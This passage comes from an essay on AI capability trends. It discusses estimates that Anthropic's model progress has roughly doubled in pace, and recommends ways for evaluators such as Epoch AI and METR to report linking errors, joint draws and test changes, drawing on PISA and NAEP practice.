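The ratio does have one advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on the scale's unit. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, using the October 2024 version instead of the June one. If Anthropic's other anchor was GPT-5, the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated imply that this mistake stretched every gap by about 24%. Both slopes would then be too steep by the same proportion, and their ratio would be unaffected.

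The weak link to public data also matters little for this comparison, since Anthropic can run all its own models on the same internal tests, but it matters more when the comparison includes other developers' models. The choice of tests matters in either case. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. He says Mythos Preview made about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates of its public score put it roughly on trend. A reader replied that those estimates used the same Anthropic scores, converted to allow comparison with other developers' models. If the reader is right, Mythos Preview was a large advance over Anthropic's earlier models but roughly on trend for the industry.

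### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied the question from August to October 2026 with much better data, including scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This would be a second acceleration, because that baseline period starts at about the time of the first.

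*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's estimates. The table also includes dprkay's two outside fits to the same graph, from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

| Analysis of capability scores | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, range over other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
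| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview plus a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, same but with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The choice of analysis lowers the bottom of the range much more than the interval suggests. METR allows for this in its overall judgement, saying it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The result is lower when all developers are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

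Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio of the new pace to the old from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to maintain. dprkay agrees that there was more than a jump, but suspects the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently doubled it.

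METR also relied on evidence that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore relies more on the capability scores than METR did.

A slope ratio cannot identify the cause of a change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause, that Anthropic's trend broke because the company shifted to large-scale training of reasoning models, as OpenAI had a year earlier.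 Each company would then have doubled its pace once, and no company would be moving at four times the original speed.

The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra believes METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

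In August, Anthropic said in a public document that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that document. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even if METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered every source of error, the chance that the pace has more than doubled would be only about 40%.

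## What should be published with a long-run AI trend?

Anyone who publishes a long-run AI trend should release enough data for readers to calculate the uncertainty of any comparison they want to make. A trend line with a single error band isn't enough. Evaluators could easily add most of the missing figures, because they already calculate them or have the data to do so. Running old models on new tests is more expensive, and evaluators have to do it before developers withdraw the models.

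Existing statistical advice for AI evaluations is mostly useful for scores on a single test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends wider standard errors when questions come in related groups, and comparing two models question by question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that the usual formula makes intervals too narrow on small benchmarks. Neither paper explains how to report a trend that passes from one test to another. The school surveys are a better guide for that.

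### Separate figures for each source of error

A single interval mixes errors that behave differently. Running a model more times reduces the error from a limited number of attempts but not the error from the choice of tasks. Linking error cancels out of some comparisons but not others. PISA publishes its link errors separately from each country's sampling error, so readers can combine the errors that apply to a given comparison.

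Epoch AI is close to being able to do the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how it scores models on mathematics or software engineering benchmarks alone. It takes about 1,000 draws of the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index. For each draw, it resamples a model's benchmark results ten times and recalculates the model's score. The interval comes from all 10,000 scores together, but the same scores would also show how much each source contributes:

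$$\sigma_{\text{scale}}^2 = V_{\text{means}} - \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{10}$$

Here *V*_within is the average variance among the ten scores from one draw, *V*_means is the variance of the 1,000 averages, and *σ*_scale is the error from the difficulties and slopes. The formula subtracts a tenth of *V*_within because an average of ten scores still contains some resampling noise.

If *V*_within is 4 and *V*_means is 1.4, the difficulties and slopes contribute an error of 1 point and the choice of benchmarks contributes 2. Testing the model on more benchmarks would therefore reduce the error more than improving the scale. Calculating this split takes a few lines of code.

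METR could run its bootstrap several times, redrawing only attempts in one version and only task families in another. According to Kwa's note for METR, the existing analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the intervals. The extra runs would therefore multiply the computing time but need little extra work from staff. METR should also report a separate figure for errors in human task times, because its interval doesn't fully cover them.

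### A linking error for each pair of periods

In PISA 2018, link errors ranged from 1.5 to 7.8 points depending on the subject and the earlier round, so a single typical figure would have been badly wrong for many comparisons.

The ECI has no rounds, but Epoch AI could choose fixed dates, such as the start of each year. For each pair of dates, it would repeatedly redraw the benchmarks, refit the index and record how far the frontier moved between the two dates. The standard deviation of those movements is the linking error for that pair. Five dates give ten pairs, which fit in a small table. Repeating the full Bayesian fit hundreds of times would be slow, but the older least-squares method is probably good enough, and Epoch AI still uses it for its mathematics and software scores.

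A test with distinct versions, like METR's, needs two figures for each pair of versions, one for how far the scale shifted and one for how much it stretched. METR's side-by-side results for seven models are enough to estimate both. From version 1.0 to 1.1, horizons hardly shifted on average, but the scale stretched by a factor of 1.26, with a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% interval from 1.08 to 1.45. That interval assumes the seven models' errors are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, with these figures in the release notes, readers would have known that doubling times depend on the suite.

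### Draws that keep the models together

Kwa's note describes the error bars for comparisons between models as "a bit smaller" than those for single models, but doesn't give the size of the difference. Readers can't calculate it from the models' separate intervals.

Readers could calculate the uncertainty of comparisons and trends themselves if the publisher released its joint draws as a table with one row per draw and one column per model. To compare two models, a reader would subtract one column from the other. To find the uncertainty of a trend, the reader would fit a line to each row and look at the spread of the slopes. For the ECI, 4,000 draws of about 200 models make 800,000 numbers, a file of a few megabytes. Epoch AI's software already produces these draws every time it fits the index.

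The table should contain the raw capabilities as well as the ECI scores. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two calibration points as new models arrive, and raw values would let readers convert old draws to the new scale. The table should also include the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, so that readers with results for another model can place it on the scale.

Joint draws are only useful if each row uses the same resampled tests for every model. The mathematics and software scores seem not to meet this condition, because Epoch AI describes resampling the benchmark results separately for each model. Two models' scores would then share errors in the scale but not the chance effects of which benchmarks are drawn. The ECI's Bayesian draws have a related weakness, because they treat each model's deviation on a benchmark as independent. Releasing them would therefore not replace the table of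 linking errors.

### Old scores and visible joins

Each update of the ECI can change old scores, so a reader who finds two values for one model needs to know which release each came from. For its September 2026 trend, Epoch AI used the data as of September 1 and offers that version for download. Archiving every release this way would take little storage. Each archived version should include the benchmark scores, the code, and settings such as how perfect scores are treated.

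If the method and the data change at about the same time, the publisher should also apply the new method to the old data. The difference between the old and new methods' scores on the old data is due to the method, and any further change is due to the data.

Charts should show where a trend switches from one test to another. METR drew results from its old suite in grey and those from its new suite in blue. It gave the first three points both colours, so readers can see that the early part of the new trend comes from the old suite.

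The ECI is harder to mark because its benchmarks change gradually. One option is to count, for each year, the benchmarks on which that year's models and current models both score between 10% and 90%, and to lightly shade the years with few of them. Comparisons between those years and the present rely on long chains of linked benchmarks. Epoch AI already marks a different limit in its table of trend values, which has a column for dates beyond the range of the fitted data.

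Some limits on how a trend can be used have to be explained in writing. Epoch AI tells readers not to use its mathematics and software scores to judge long-term progress in those fields, because its method scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Without that warning, a reader could plot both sets of scores and conclude that AI had improved equally fast in the two fields.

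### How much of a test should stay the same?

After PISA 2006, the survey's governing board made reliable trends its overriding priority, and the OECD asked two outside experts to review the design. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design* (2008), recommended more link items, chosen to cover the whole framework. Both reviewers had long experience of NAEP, which repeated much more of its test:

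| Test | Carried over to the next version | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NAEP reading, 2005 to 2007 | 10 of 13 blocks of questions | 77% |
| NAEP mathematics, 2005 to 2007 | 7 of 10 blocks | 70% |
| PISA mathematics, 2003 to 2006 | 48 of 85 questions | 56% |
| PISA reading, 2000 to 2003 | 28 of 141 questions | 20% |
| METR, version 1.0 to 1.1 | 155 of 170 tasks | 91% |
| METR, unchanged tasks only | 102 of 170 tasks | 60% |

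METR kept an unusually large share of its old tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 still fell by a fifth. So a large overlap doesn't guarantee a stable trend, especially when the added tasks differ from the old ones. Mazzeo and von Davier knew of no compelling research on how much overlap is enough.

They did propose a way to judge the result. A trend is stable if several collections of link items, each a reasonable measure of the subject in its own right, give much the same answer. An AI evaluator could divide its tasks into two comparable halves before seeing any results and publish the trend for each. If the halves are independent, half the gap between the two estimates is a rough standard error for the full set. Doubling times of 120 and 140 days would suggest a standard error of about 10 days. (A single split is a matter of luck, so it is better to average over many.)

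The consortium that ran PISA agreed that more link items would reduce the link error, but its main objection was that the reviewers had proposed solutions without establishing that there was a problem. Nobody had defined how stable the trends needed to be, and the reviewers did not estimate how much extra link items would help. They had found that reading scores in 8 of 38 countries changed more between 2003 and 2006 than any state's had between recent NAEP rounds, but some of those changes may have been real.

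That criticism of the advice was fair for PISA, but it is weaker for AI because METR's change of tasks showed that the choice of tasks can change a headline figure. The gain is also easy to estimate in the simplest case, where doubling the number of independent link items reduces the linking error by 29%.

Reusing questions saves the cost of writing new ones, but it means publishing fewer questions. METR could save a lot this way, since Kwa describes building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive".

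### Keeping the conditions the same

Mazzeo and von Davier also wanted PISA to repeat whole clusters of questions, in the same position and with the same time limit, because of NAEP's 1986 reading anomaly. When NAEP compared the two test designs in 1988, the design alone changed average scores by 2 to 8 points, depending on the pupils' age. For the two older groups, the effect was larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

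An AI evaluator's equivalents are the prompt, the tools, the limit on attempts or computing, and the scoring rules. If one of these must change, the evaluator should run some models under both conditions, as METR did when it replaced its software. Mazzeo and von Davier warn that surveys can often make only one average adjustment from such a study, which fails if the effect varies between countries. An average adjustment would also fail if the effect varies between models, and METR's new software affected GPT-4o much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

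Scoring is easier to check. The reviewers suggested having current markers re-mark answers from earlier rounds. People who evaluate AI models can do this even for models that no longer exist, if they kept the transcripts. If a new scoring program gives the old answers different marks, the difference cannot come from the models. For most of the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI publishes logs of every exchange with the model and of how each answer was scored.

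### Planning the next link

An evaluator that expects to replace its tasks should decide early which old models to run again. To measure a stretch of the scale, the models need to be far apart:

$$\text{SE}(\text{stretch}) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where *xᵢ* is the base-2 logarithm of model *i*'s old horizon and *s* is the typical distance of the models from the fitted line. For METR's seven models, *s* is 0.37 doublings, which gives the standard error of 0.07 above. Seven models clustered at the two ends of the same range would have given about 0.05. A few in the middle are still worth including, because otherwise nobody would notice if the relationship were curved.

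Losing access to old models is the problem that evaluators can't fix later. METR lost access to some models before it could run them on its new tasks, but it tested o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 before their developer withdrew them. When a developer announces that it will withdraw a model, evaluators should routinely run that model on all their tasks, including unreleased ones, and keep the transcripts. Developers could help by giving evaluators continued access. This would require some computing and the upkeep of a model that few customers want.

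Models with downloadable weights are a useful backup because nobody can withdraw the copies. Llama 2-70B, Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 cover a wide range, with ECI scores of about 114, 129, 140 and 146 in September 2026. Open-weight models shouldn't be the only link, because their developers may optimise more for benchmarks and they don't reach the current frontier.

The other half of the link is a stable set of private tasks. Keeping them private makes it less likely that developers train on them, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI compromises by showing models' full answers only for ten public questions. A private set also needs tasks of many lengths and difficulties, because a task links two generations of models only if each sometimes passes it and sometimes fails it. The tasks will eventually need replacing, and replacing perhaps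 a quarter at a time, starting with the easiest, would keep a large overlap between consecutive versions.

### A sample report for the ECI and time horizons

The table below applies this standard to the ECI of September 2026 and to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons. "Calculable" means outsiders can compute the figure from public data. Epoch AI offers its benchmark results for download, its *Overview* links to code for the index, and METR has put the data for both suites in a public repository.

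| What to report | ECI | Time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Score with an interval | Published: Claude Fable 5, 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Published: Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Recent rate of progress | Published: 14 points a year since September 2024 | Published: doubling every 131 days since 2023 |
| Interval for that rate | Calculable: about 12–17.5 points a year | Published: 107–161 days |
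| Error from attempts alone | Calculable for tests that Epoch AI runs; missing for many others | Calculable |
| Error from the choice of benchmarks or tasks | Calculable | Calculable |
| Error from human task times | Not applicable | Missing; an outside estimate widens intervals by 14% |
| Linking error between periods or versions | Calculable | Calculable from version 1.0 to 1.1: stretch of 1.26, standard error at least 0.07 |
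| Joint draws | Calculable by refitting the index | Calculable by rerunning the bootstrap |
| Archived scores | Published for September 1, 2026 | Published for both versions |
| Marks where tests join | Missing | Published |
| Old models on the new tasks | Not applicable, as there are no separate versions | Published for 14 of 33 models; missing for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
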